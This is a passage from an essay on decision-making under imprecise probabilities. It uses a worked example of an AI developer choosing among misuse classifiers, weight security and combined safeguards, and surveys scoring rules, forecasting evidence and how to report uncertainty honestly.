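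Unequal weights don't solve this, because any weighted average of Ana's and Ben's probabilities and of their values makes the package worth less than 9.2 million, unless it adopts one person's whole view. The compromise then ranks some certain benefit just below 9.2 million above the package, while Ana and Ben both prefer the package. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that when a group's members differ in both their probabilities and their values, no single pair of a probability and a utility respects every unanimous preference, except a pair held by one of the members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this result as an argument for sets of probabilities. A group that ranks options only where everyone agrees avoids the problem, because it keeps the shared preference for the package.

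The result doesn't apply if the members disagree only about *p*, because averaging their probabilities then preserves every preference they share. Net benefit is measured in one common unit, so the result doesn't apply to the company as long as everyone accepts that unit, but it can if they disagree about how bad sabotage is compared with fraud.

It is also debatable whether Ana and Ben's agreement deserves respect. They agree on the package only because each thinks the other is badly wrong about *p*. If they exchanged evidence and both settled on 0.5, then with the same values as before, each would value the package at 6 million and prefer the certain 8 million. The compromise may therefore be a better guide to what they would choose after sharing their evidence.

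### A best guess and its resilience

Defenders of precision can explain the difference between the two coins without using a range. Brian Skyrms's idea of resilience is that a probability based on plenty of evidence changes less when new evidence arrives. If someone starts by considering every bias equally likely, one head raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.67 for the previously untossed coin, but only to 0.505 for a coin that has already landed heads fifty times in a hundred tosses.

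A company can report this difference. It might write that *p* is 0.525 and that another month of investigation would probably move it by less than 0.05, or that a month could easily move it by 0.2. The mixed package ranks first whenever *p* is between 0.417 and 0.625, so it would probably keep its lead in the first case but might well lose it in the second. Readers then learn a good deal about how far to trust the ranking, and the company can still give its best guess.

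The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that resilience can't justify preferring a bet on the well-tested coin, because both bets have the same expected value. A rule that gave extra weight to resilient probabilities could justify it, but would depart from the standard theory as much as credal sets do. Defenders of precise probabilities can reply that there is no good reason to prefer either coin for a single bet.

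DiGiovanni's objection that a number can be stable without being justified seems stronger. If the company chose 0.525 only because it is the middle of a range, and no evidence about theft is likely to arrive this year, the number will probably still be 0.525 in December, even though the company never had a reason to prefer it to 0.45. The company could instead describe how the number would respond to evidence it doesn't expect to get. That would help the reader, but it wouldn't justify starting at 0.525.

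### Arbitrary endpoints

A range of probabilities needs exact endpoints. Carr asks how evidence that can't single out one probability that the stranger's next object will be toothpaste could single out the range from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of 0.2 to 0.80001. Carr considers three replies and thinks that each fails to defend the view that evidence can require imprecision.

A defender of imprecise probabilities can reply that two ranges with different upper limits are both acceptable. But a defender of precision can also say that several precise probabilities are acceptable, and there is still a sharp line between the acceptable upper limits and the rest. Another reply is that the range should be 0 to 1 unless one knows the objective chances. Hardly anyone does, so nearly all uncertain beliefs would have the widest possible range. Carr takes most seriously the reply that the range has blurred edges,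 with some probabilities counting for more than others. Carr suggests that these weights are just the person's own probabilities about what the evidence supports. Anyone who averages with these weights ends up with a single probability again.

The last step requires averaging, but someone could have a rough sense that 0.5 fits the evidence better than 0.31 without having weights exact enough to average. Carr doesn't claim to have ruled out every reply. Carr's own view also doesn't give the company a value for *p*. Carr recommends being uncertain about which probability is rational, and says that the view shouldn't also include an answer to that question. A company that accepted this view would have good reason to tell its readers about the uncertainty, so a ranking alone would still leave out something important.

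DiGiovanni grants that the endpoints are arbitrary, but says that having to make some arbitrary choices is no reason to make all of them arbitrarily. This argument is more convincing when one considers the effect of a small error. A company unsure whether its lower limit should be 0.3 or 0.33 can use 0.3, because widening the set never rules out an option that was previously allowed. With a single probability, neither direction is more cautious, because raising it favours the classifiers and lowering it favours weight security. However, a company that widens its set at every doubt may end up unable to rule anything out.

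### Evidence that nobody can weigh

Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, argues that evidence always supports precise probabilities, but that people aren't always obliged to have them. In Schoenfield's example, a detective knows that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 accuse Smith, whose gun killed the victim and who has a criminal record. But Smith has an alibi, Jones's footprints were at the scene, and a lie detector that is right 71% of the time points to Jones. The detective has no idea who did it, and still wouldn't after learning that 69 witnesses accused Smith, not 68, so the detective's probability that Smith did it wasn't exactly 0.5 before.

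Schoenfield thinks this is a reasonable state of mind for someone with a human brain. Unlike what the evidence supports, what people ought to believe depends on their abilities. For example, mathematics determines whether the millionth digit of pi is even, but someone who hasn't worked it out should suspend judgement. Similarly, the detective's evidence may support an exact probability that only a perfect reasoner could find.

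This view also gives a different explanation of why some questions seem to have no precise answer, which is that the evidence is too complicated to combine. Schoenfield's example is the number of men in Bulgaria who stand on their heads on an average Sunday. Schoenfield argues that people have plenty of evidence about this, including what they know about Bulgaria's population and the popularity of yoga in Europe, although most would say they have almost none. Some of a company's uncertainty about theft is probably like this, especially if it has years of access logs that nobody has studied properly.

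The encyclopedia replies that complexity explains only some cases, and that Schoenfield hasn't shown that evidence can never be imprecise in itself. If there has never been a theft of the relevant kind, it is hard to see how even a perfect reader of the logs would arrive at 0.47 rather than 0.48. Schoenfield answers that the same evidence may support more than one precise probability. But then two perfect reasoners might have values of 0.4 and 0.65, rank the safeguards differently and both be rational, so neither could present their ranking as the only one the evidence supports. On Schoenfield's view, a company of ordinary people may also reasonably have no ranking.

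### Having to choose anyway

The company may have no ranking, as it claimed, even though it will have to buy something. Some people think the purchase will reveal a ranking, but the small-improvement test already gives one reason to doubt this, and Mark Kaplan gives another. A person who has to name a number may say 0.8 without having a reason to choose it, and Kaplan accuses those who assume there was a reason of "false precision". The company might also buy the mixed package because it can install that package by March, which would be a good reason but would reveal nothing about *p*.

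The company could also settle on a number. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, argue that it can be rational to move from an imprecise belief to a precise one without new evidence, but never to move arbitrarily from a precise belief to an imprecise one. If they are right, a company may adopt 0.525 to get on with its work, and a ranking based on that number would be sincere. The ranking would still mislead readers who assumed the number came from the evidence, so the company should say how it chose the number.

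### Three reports of the same evidence

The company could report its findings in any of these forms, each using the net benefits from the five-safeguard example:

| Form of report | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Ranking alone | 1. Mixed package (6.05). 2. General measure (5.7). 3. Classifiers (5.25). 4. Stricter classifiers (4.88). 5. Weight security (4.75). |
| Ranking with a sensitivity analysis | The same list, with a note that it assumes *p* = 0.525. Weight security comes first if *p* is below 0.417, and the classifiers come first if it is above 0.625. |
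| Survivors with the assumptions that separate them | The stricter classifiers are worse than the ordinary ones for every *p* from 0.3 to 0.75, so we dropped them. The other four are incomparable. Weight security is best below 0.417, the mixed package from there to 0.625, and the classifiers above that. The general measure is never best, but it is better than the mixed package below 0.35. |

The ranking makes weight security look like the worst option, even though it is the best one if *p* is below 0.417. The stricter classifiers rank above it, although they are never the best choice when the ordinary ones are available. A manager who kept only the top four options for further study would therefore keep the stricter classifiers and discard weight security, which might be the best option. The scores also put the mixed package 0.35 ahead of the general measure, but the difference could be anywhere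 from −0.1 to 0.8.

A sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result changes when the inputs do, corrects most of this. But readers may still take 0.525 for the most likely value when it is only the midpoint. They may also read the mixed package's lead over about 46% of the range as a 46% chance that it is best. And they may assume that the analysis covers combinations of errors when the analyst changed one input at a time. For example, if the general measure were worth 6 instead of 5.7 and *p* stayed at 0.525, the mixed package would still lead, with 6.05. If *p* were 0.4 and the general measure were still worth 5.7, the mixed package would lead with 5.8. But if both inputs changed, the general measure would lead by 0.2.

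AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes research which found that when a source gave the uncertainty of a number, people became less confident in the number, as they should, but didn't lose trust in the source. Companies sometimes worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. The finding is encouraging for a ranking with a sensitivity analysis, but it is weaker evidence about how readers would react to an unordered list.

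The list of survivors contains the same thresholds as the sensitivity analysis, but has no default winner for a busy reader to pick. The main danger is that readers will take "incomparable" to mean "equally good" and buy the cheapest survivor, although the wrong choice could cost them 4 million if *p* is 0.3 and 5 million if it is 0.75. They may also conclude that the company knows nothing, or buy the safeguard they already wanted and cite the report in support. Others may wrongly think that the stricter classifiers are a bad product. These are the second-best of the five at *p* = 0.75, and would be the best choice for any *p* above 0.65 if the ordinary classifiers were no longer sold.

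A list of surviving options can also conceal the analysts' opinion. If they think *p* is probably above 0.5, leaving this out would be insincere, even if they can't defend an exact number. They can state it in a sentence, with their reasons, and let readers decide how much it should count. If they have no such opinion, they should say so, because many readers will assume that an expert who declines to rank the options has a private favourite.

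## What testing shows about ranges and point estimates

If exact probabilities are mostly guesswork, rounding them off should make forecasts no less accurate. A large forecasting tournament allowed researchers to check.

### What rounding costs

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the tournament, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed.

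The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then divided the probability scale into equal bands, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its band, and scored the forecasts again. With two bands, forecasts of 60% and 98% both become 75%. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score.

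| Forecasters | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their original scores were close to zero. A correct forecast of 98% scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 75% raises the score to 0.0625. Their median losses were smaller, at 10%, 55% and 142%. But rounding made every group less accurate, on subjects that many foreign policy analysts had thought too complex for numbers. Having an hour of training and working in a team were each associated with more informative precision, while education and numeracy made little difference.

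This is good evidence against refusing to give a best guess. People's estimates can contain information even when people can't justify the last digit. If a company puts *p*, the probability that harm comes through hosted access, between 0.3 and 0.75, its analysts may still know something about where in that range it lies. The range is nearly as wide as one of the two bands, and using those bands reduced trained teams' accuracy by almost half.

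However, none of the forecasters gave a range, so the study only compared exact numbers with other exact numbers. Rounding loses information if the forecaster has a definite probability, as on Levi's black-box reading, but someone who really can't choose between 0.3 and 0.75 has no definite probability to round. The tournament also required a number for every answer, so it can't show how accurate people would have been if they had been free to decline.

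Friedman and colleagues warn that their data don't cover forecasts several years ahead. Rare AI catastrophes also differ from the events in their data in having very small probabilities. In the lowest of the seven bands, from 0 to 14%, rounding made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, it made the average score 3.4% worse but the median slightly better. Rounding a 0.3% risk of catastrophe to 7% would clearly be a mistake, but it would take a very long time to confirm that from outcomes. Two of the biorisk experts' median estimates were 0.3% and 1.25% a year. A century without an epidemic would have a probability of 74% under the first and 28% under the second, so even that would be weak evidence about which was right.

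Some questions about safeguards are much more like those in the tournament, such as whether a red team will get past the new classifier within three months, or how many accounts the company will ban for misuse this quarter. The company can ask for exact probabilities on these questions, score them and learn whose numbers to trust. But skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting the pace of AI progress, which superforecasters have badly underestimated.

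### Rewarding an honest number

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so reporting anything else makes the expected score worse. A score with this property is strictly proper.

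Many natural scores don't make it best for forecasters to report what they believe. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square. Someone who believed an event was 60% likely and reported a probability *q* would expect a penalty of 0.6 − 0.2*q*. This is lowest when *q* is 1, so their best report would be 100%.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no strictly proper score exists for lower and upper probabilities if the score is a single real number. For example, suppose a company uses the Brier score, where lower is better, for exact forecasts and wants to reward people who honestly report "30% to 70%". If it gives that report a fixed penalty of 0.2, someone who believes exactly 50% does better by falsely reporting the range, because they expect a Brier score of 0.25 for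 reporting 50%. If the company raises the fixed penalty to 0.25 or more, that person no longer gains by pretending, but someone who really has the range can do at least as well by reporting 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Making the penalty depend on the outcome doesn't help. If people who believe an exact probability have no reason to report a range, some single number does at least as well as that range whether or not the event happens.

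Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they should be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the result to argue that these claims can't both be right. A defender of ranges can reasonably answer that accuracy on a single numerical scale isn't all that matters in a belief, but that leaves a company with no simple way to pay for honest ranges.

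Exact forecasts also lose their advantage when they affect the outcome. Suppose an analyst reports a 60% chance of theft, the company buys security for its model weights, and no theft occurs. The analyst gets a poor score even though the warning was useful. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that in general the only proper score for such forecasts is one that gives every report the same score. Asking for a separate forecast for each possible purchase helps only partly, since the company never observes what would have happened with the safeguards it didn't buy. The paper describes a scheme that rewards honest forecasts about the action taken but also rewards misreporting about the other action.

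### Drawing out an honest range

The impossibility result assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how the decision maker will turn a range into a decision. A forecaster whose probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.7 may then be unable to rank two possible reports, just as two safeguards can be impossible to rank. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), the decision maker avoids this problem by announcing its method beforehand. It then pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of what the decision earns.

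When the forecaster knows which single rule the company will use, an honest report is among the best options, but other reports can do equally well. If the company always uses the midpoint, "30% to 70%" and "50%" lead to the same decision and the same pay. Singh and colleagues solve this by choosing the rule at random after the report. For example, the company might draw a weight between 0 and 1 and act on the corresponding point between the two ends of the range. The forecaster knows how likely each weight is but not which one will come up, so misplacing either end of the range lowers their expected pay. Under these conditions, the score is strictly proper for ranges.

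The method works only if the forecaster uses the company's randomly drawn weight to judge each report's prospects. A forecaster who sees no reason to do that again has no way to compare the reports. The method also requires a different best action for every probability. The company has only five safeguards to choose from, and the classifiers are best for every *p* above 0.625, so an upper limit of 0.7 often leads to the same purchase as one of 0.75. The company could avoid this by basing the forecaster's pay on Brier scores instead of purchases. But it would still need to observe the outcome, and the pay would have to outweigh anything the forecaster gains if the company buys one safeguard rather than another.

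In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues ask which single forecasts a person with a set of probabilities could submit under a strictly proper score, given their decision rule. Under E-admissibility, these are exactly the probabilities in the set. Maximality also allows everything between them, so the allowed forecasts can't be used to distinguish experts who are split between 0.3 and 0.7 from experts who accept the whole range. Gamma-maximin usually leaves one number, which for the Brier score is 0.5 whenever the range includes it. An interviewer could recover the set by asking someone who follows E-admissibility for every forecast they would submit, but the score only gives that person a reason to submit one, not to list them all.

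### How readers respond to ranges

An honest range may still be unhelpful if it makes readers distrust the report. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Adding a numerical range to the estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no clear effect on trust in the source. Trust fell more when the text said only that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for the source.

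The researchers repeated the test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They considered the figure less certain than readers who saw 3.9% alone did, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also found that giving a range had little effect on trust. They tested 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a COVID-19 hospitalization rate of 17% and a range from 10% to 34%. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, included projections of future deaths, which are closer to a forecast about safeguards, and the range again had little effect on trust.

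These results are less reassuring for a company that reports only a range, because most of the ranges tested came with a best estimate. One of the online experiments also tested a range alone, in a statement that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000". Trust in the number fell by about a third of a standard deviation, but trust in the officials responsible didn't fall. If the company's analysts have a best guess, giving it alongside the range should help.

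Readers may also fail to notice how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, people considered the figure about equally uncertain. A reader who treats 0.3–0.75 and 0.5–0.55 alike misses most of what the company meant. Stating which safeguards survive, and which values of *p* would change the answer, shows readers why the width matters, which the two numbers alone may not do.

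Readers may also apply a decision rule of their own. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) reports experiments in which people who saw several evenly spread forecasts gave the worst one more weight than the best. This resembles a mild form of Gamma-maximin. When most of the forecasts clustered near one end, people sometimes discounted the outlier, which maximality never allows.

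Disclosing uncertainty about how well a safeguard works can also make people less willing to use it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports randomized trials of ways to present evidence that glasses protect against COVID-19, in which showing the margin of error made people less likely to say they would wear them. That may be a reasonable response to weak evidence, but it gives anyone promoting a safeguard a motive to leave out the margin of error.

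### Who gains from a wide range

A developer pays for its safeguards but doesn't bear all the harm they prevent, so it may prefer a cheaper safeguard to one with a higher net benefit. Suppose the general measure is the cheapest of the five and the evidence supports a lower limit of 0.36 for *p*. With that limit, maximality rules out the general measure in favour of the mixed package. If the developer reports 0.3 instead, it can buy the general measure and claim that nothing was shown to be better.

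A forced ranking would prevent this trick, because no value of *p* puts the general measure first. But it makes another trick easier, since a developer that wants the classifiers can just claim a best guess of 0.65, which is inside the range and which nobody can refute. Under E-admissibility, a developer is still tempted to widen the range. If the evidence supports 0.45 to 0.6, only the mixed package is ever best, but reporting 0.4 to 0.65 makes the classifiers and weight security admissible again.

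Experiments confirm that people use vagueness to persuade. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) found in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* that incentives to persuade made people 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose words over numbers. In one of their two studies, academics described research findings to policymakers. The messages did persuade the people who received them. A numerical range is harder to abuse than a word like "significant" because it commits the developer to two limits.

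Punishing developers whose estimates turn out badly could make the ranges even wider. Schervish and colleagues imagine a bookmaker who must quote one price to buy a bet and another to sell it, to a gambler who already knows the result. The bookmaker's only safe choice is to buy at 0 and sell at 1. This is the range from 0 to 1, which gives no information. A developer that expects a hostile and better-informed auditor has a similar reason to report a wide range.

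According to the review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, people may respond better to advice with a narrow range than with a wide one. A consultant who wants to look competent therefore has a reason to understate the uncertainty.

Whether a wide range helps the developer depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator can require the mixed package only when it is better under every distribution, a wide range protects the developer. But if the developer must buy the mixed package unless it can show that the general measure is at least as good under every distribution, widening the range only hurts the developer. To avoid the purchase, the developer would have to argue, with evidence, that *p* is never above 0.35.

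### Making developers bet on their own compliance

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licensing scheme that puts the burden of proof on developers. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn, up to a cap, depending on how its system performs in tests. The regulator designs the licences so that a developer can expect to earn back the fee if its system complies with the rules, but not if it breaks them. Developers know more about their systems than the regulator does, so those whose systems break the rules should decide to stay out.

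By the main theorem, such licences exist if and only if the set of test-result distributions that count as non-compliant is a credal set, which here means closed and convex. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Suppose the rules require a filter to block 90% of hacking requests and 90% of dangerous biology requests. One filter blocks 100% and 84%, and another blocks 84% and 100%, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of them at random blocks 92% of both kinds and passes. But its expected earnings under any licence are the average of the two filters' expected earnings, so no licence can keep both filters out and let the mixture in. Random mixing is also a problem in practice, because an attacker who keeps trying will soon reach the filter that is weaker against their kind of request.

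A checklist on which developers must pass every item often lets a mixture of failing systems pass. The regulator can prevent this by treating every such mixture as failing, but it may then refuse a single filter that does block 92% of both kinds of input it should block. In one experiment, an image classifier that complied earned the licence's maximum of 250, while one that relied on misleading background scenery earned less than its fee of 15.

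The scheme could help with safeguards that a regulator can test repeatedly, such as misuse classifiers. A developer would gain nothing by claiming to be unsure how well its classifier works, since its earnings depend on the tests. But the credal set in the theorem describes which test results break the rules, not the developer's range for *p*, and the scheme can't be used to check whether 0.3 to 0.75 is an honest statement about theft and misuse. The scheme also assumes that developers respond rationally to expected earnings, and losing an entry fee is a small deterrent if the possible harm is a catastrophe.

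### Checking a stated range

An auditor can start by testing a developer's ranges on questions whose outcomes are known. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a test for a series of ranges, in which the number of events that happen should lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If a developer gives a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for each of twenty possible security incidents, between four and eight should occur. The auditor has to allow for chance, because if every incident independently had a probability of exactly 0.2, fewer than four would occur about 41% of the time even though the ranges were right.

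A developer that answers "0 to 1" every time always passes this test, so the auditor must also look at the width of the ranges. The auditor can, for example, ask for a best guess with each range and give each guess a Brier score. If the best guesses are consistently good but the ranges are very wide, the developer probably knows more than its ranges suggest.

The auditor can work out which limit matters in the range that decides the purchase. For the general measure, it is the lower limit, so the developer should have to produce evidence specifically for the values from 0.3 to 0.35. Better still, the developer should record its range, with reasons for both limits, before it knows what each safeguard will cost.

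The auditor can also compare what the developer tells different audiences. If the developer gives its insurer a narrow range for the risk of theft and its regulator a wide one, on the same evidence and for the same period, it should explain why. Finally, an independent panel can set its own range without knowing which safeguard the developer prefers. A difference between the panel's range and the developer's doesn't prove dishonesty, because the developer may have better information, but the auditor can then ask to see that information.

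## Choosing among the safeguards that survive

Scoring rules such as Gamma-maximin are one way to choose one of the surviving safeguards. There are other ways, and they don't all lead to the same choice.

### Caution among the best options

In Levi's own theory, the decision maker first keeps only the E-admissible options, then takes the most secure of them, which can mean the one with the highest lower expectation. In the five-safeguard example, the classifiers have a lower expectation of 3 million, weight security 2.5 million and the mixed package 5.6 million, so the company buys the mixed package. Gamma-maximin alone would pick the general measure, whose lower expectation is 5.7 million. Using both steps gives the company a lower expectation that is 0.1 million smaller, but ensures that it buys a safeguard at least one committee member ranks first.

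The result can depend on a product that the company doesn't buy. If only the mixed package and the general measure are for sale, the general measure is best when *p* is below 0.35 and the mixed package is best when *p* is above it. Levi's second step then picks the general measure. If a supplier also offers weight security, the members who put *p* below 0.35 prefer it to the general measure, so the general measure is no longer E-admissible and the company buys the mixed package. But those members don't get weight security either, and they still prefer the general measure to the mixed package.

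Levi's rule also inherits Gamma-maximin's sensitivity to background harm. When the calculation includes 8 million of unpreventable misuse harm, its choice also switches to the classifiers.

The general measure fails E-admissibility only because it stops beating the mixed package at *p* = 0.35 and doesn't start beating weight security until *p* = 0.43. Someone might also think this is too harsh. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a rule between maximality and E-admissibility for such cases. It keeps an option if the distributions that favour it over its different rivals are close enough together. With a tolerance of 0.1 for *p*, the general measure stays on the list and Levi's second step picks it, but with a tolerance of 0.05, the company buys the mixed package. It is hard to see how the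 company could use evidence about theft and misuse to choose the tolerance.

### Keeping what is already installed

The economist Truman Bewley suggested in 1986 that people with incomplete preferences keep the status quo unless some alternative is better under every distribution in their set. Under this rule, if the company already has the general measure, it makes no change, because the mixed package is between 0.1 worse and 0.8 better, and none of the other three alternatives is better throughout the range. If it has the stricter classifiers, it switches to the ordinary ones and stays with them. Two companies with the same evidence may therefore keep different safeguards for years because they started with different ones.

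The staff know the present system and the company has already paid to install it, but these ordinary reasons not to switch should be counted in the net benefits. If switching would cost 0.3 million, the mixed package's advantage falls by that amount, to between −0.4 and 0.5 million. Bewley's rule favours the present safeguard even after the company has counted all such costs, and that extra preference needs a separate defence. One defence is that changes bring problems nobody predicted. Another is that salespeople will find it harder to talk the company into a change if it requires a clear reason to switch.

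The rule gives less guidance to a company with no safeguard. All five safeguards are better than nothing at every *p* in the range, so under the rule the company should buy one, but the rule doesn't determine which one.

The company may also be able to put off the decision. In *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, Hill (2018) describes deferral as leaving the choice to someone else, to one's future self or to nature. This can be sensible, but how much the company loses by waiting depends on which safeguards it has in the meantime. If benefits arrive evenly over the year, a company that waits three months instead of buying the mixed package now loses at least 1.4 million if it is unprotected, and at most 0.2 million if it has the general measure.

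### Picking one, or tossing a coin

E-admissibility permits any of the three surviving safeguards, so the company could pick one arbitrarily. This is quick, and nobody has to invent a reason. But it also lets a manager choose a favourite supplier's product without explaining why.

A lottery would take away the manager's influence, but most lotteries over the survivors are a bad idea. Tossing a coin between the classifiers and weight security has an expected net benefit of 5 whatever *p* is. The mixed package is worth at least 5.6. Drawing one of the three survivors at random is worth between 5.2 and 5.5, which is also less than the mixed package at every *p*. (The lottery that beats the general measure uses weight security and the mixed package.)

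Jansen and colleagues prove in general that a lottery is E-admissible only if all the options it might select tie for best under the same distribution. Weight security and the mixed package tie for best at *p* = 0.417, and the mixed package and the classifiers tie for best at 0.625, so the company may toss a coin between the two options in either pair. It may not toss a coin between the classifiers and weight security, because they are equal at 0.5, where the mixed package is better, with a value of 6.

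So the company may buy either the classifiers or weight security, but it shouldn't toss a coin between them, because every committee member would rather have the mixed package than the toss, though some will be glad of the result once the coin has landed. The same problem can arise with free picking. If the directors expect that the meeting is as likely to end with the classifiers as with weight security, depending on who speaks last, then the meeting is a coin toss to them. They would do better to agree on the mixed package beforehand.

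### Combining safeguards

When the evidence can't show which of two safeguards is better, it is natural to buy some of each. In the simplest case, half the money buys half the benefit, so splitting the budget evenly between classifiers and weight security would be worth 5 in either state, the same as the coin toss. The mixed package does better than this, because it is worth 7 if harm comes through hosted access and 5 if it comes through stolen weights. That is plausible if the company makes the cheapest and most useful improvements of each kind first. A split would be worth less than in the simplest case if one of the protections has to be complete, as weight security may have to be.

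A combination of safeguards is a new option that needs its own estimates, so the company should add it to the list before applying E-admissibility. Analysts do this in Robust Decision Making, a method the RAND Corporation developed for problems without reliable probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes a RAND study of climate policy that compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and both together. The researchers simulated each policy under 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if buyers had varied preferences and if either the technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. Averaging separate results for the tax and the subsidy wouldn't have revealed these conditions.

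Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Tighter control of the weights might keep engineers from retraining the classifiers quickly after attackers find a new trick. Suppose this costs 1 million if harm comes through hosted access, so that the mixed package is worth 6 and 5 instead of 7 and 5. The package is then never the best option. The general measure is best when *p* is between 0.43 and 0.57, and either weight security or the classifiers are best outside that range. Even a loss of 0.4 million would lead Levi's rule to select the general measure. A company that estimated the package's value by adding up what each part achieves alone could easily miss an effect of this size, which is another reason to test safeguards together.

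### More confidence for higher stakes

All of these methods use the same credal set whatever the stakes. The economist Brian Hill thinks this is a mistake. In *Confidence and decision* (2013), he proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence people need in a probability judgement before they rely on it.

Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, gives the example of an urn of black and white balls from which someone has seen fifteen draws, nine of them black. One bet wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white. Another wins $1.5 million if it is black and loses $1 million if it is white. It seems reasonable to accept the small bet and have no settled view about the large one. But if every dollar counts the same, both bets are worth taking exactly when the probability of black is above 0.4, so maximality with a single credal set must give the same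 verdict on both.

*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2019) defends a procedure that starts with several nested credal sets. The decision maker can be more confident in a wider set because it excludes fewer probability distributions. They choose a set by judging how much is at stake and how cautious to be, then apply any of the usual decision rules to it. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had a similar idea in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they gave each distribution a degree of reliability and ignored those below a threshold that depended on the circumstances.

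Suppose the company thinks *p* is most likely between 0.5 and 0.6 but is confident only that it is between 0.3 and 0.75. Both ranges come from the same evidence.

| Stakes | Range of *p* | Survivors under maximality | Choice under Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.5 to 0.6 | Mixed package | Mixed package |
| Higher | 0.3 to 0.75 | Classifiers, weight security, mixed package, general measure | General measure |

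In the narrower range, the mixed package is worth between 6 and 6.2 and beats every other option by at least 0.2. If the stakes call for the wider range, four options still survive, and Hill (2016) distinguishes two ways to choose among them. The company can respect confidence by using only the wider range and adding a cautious rule. If that rule is Gamma-maximin, the company buys the general measure. Or it can go on hunches, using the narrower range because it has to decide, and buy the mixed package. Hill associates hunches with entrepreneurs, and respecting confidence with doctors and with governors who must decide whether to allow a nuclear plant. Choosing safeguards seems closer to the nuclear plant decision, particularly when people outside the company would suffer the harm.

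#### What counts as high stakes

Hill leaves open how to measure the stakes and lists several possibilities, such as the worst outcome that either option could produce or the largest difference between the two options in any state. By the second measure, the stakes are 10 million in the choice between the classifiers and weight security, and 1.3 million in the choice between the mixed package and the general measure. The company could then use the narrow range to prefer the mixed package to the general measure and still consider the classifiers and weight security incomparable.

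Setting the stakes separately for each pair can lead to circular preferences, however. In an example from Hill, one option pays 500 for certain. A risky option pays 4,100 in one state and loses 2,000 in the other, while a mild option pays 1,000 in the first state and nothing in the second. The best estimate of the first state's probability is 0.6. Comparisons that involve the risky option have higher stakes because of the possible loss, so they use a range from 0.4 to 0.8. Gamma-maximin then ranks the certain 500 above the risky option, whose lower expectation is 440, and the risky option above the mild one, whose lower expectation is 400. But when the mild option is compared with the certain 500, little is at stake, so the probability is exactly 0.6 and the mild option ranks higher, with an expectation of 600. Hill proves that the decision maker can be sure of avoiding such circles only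 by giving each option its own level of stakes, regardless of what it is compared with. A company could do this by setting one level for the whole purchase.

#### From climate reports to safeguards

*Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, applies the approach to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel gives ranges of probability and states its confidence in each. In 2021 it found that the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is likely between 2.5 and 4°C (high confidence) and very likely below 5°C (medium confidence), as listed in Hill's *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025). Most decision rules either cannot use these confidence labels or need exact numbers in place of "medium" and "high", whereas Hill's approach needs only their order.

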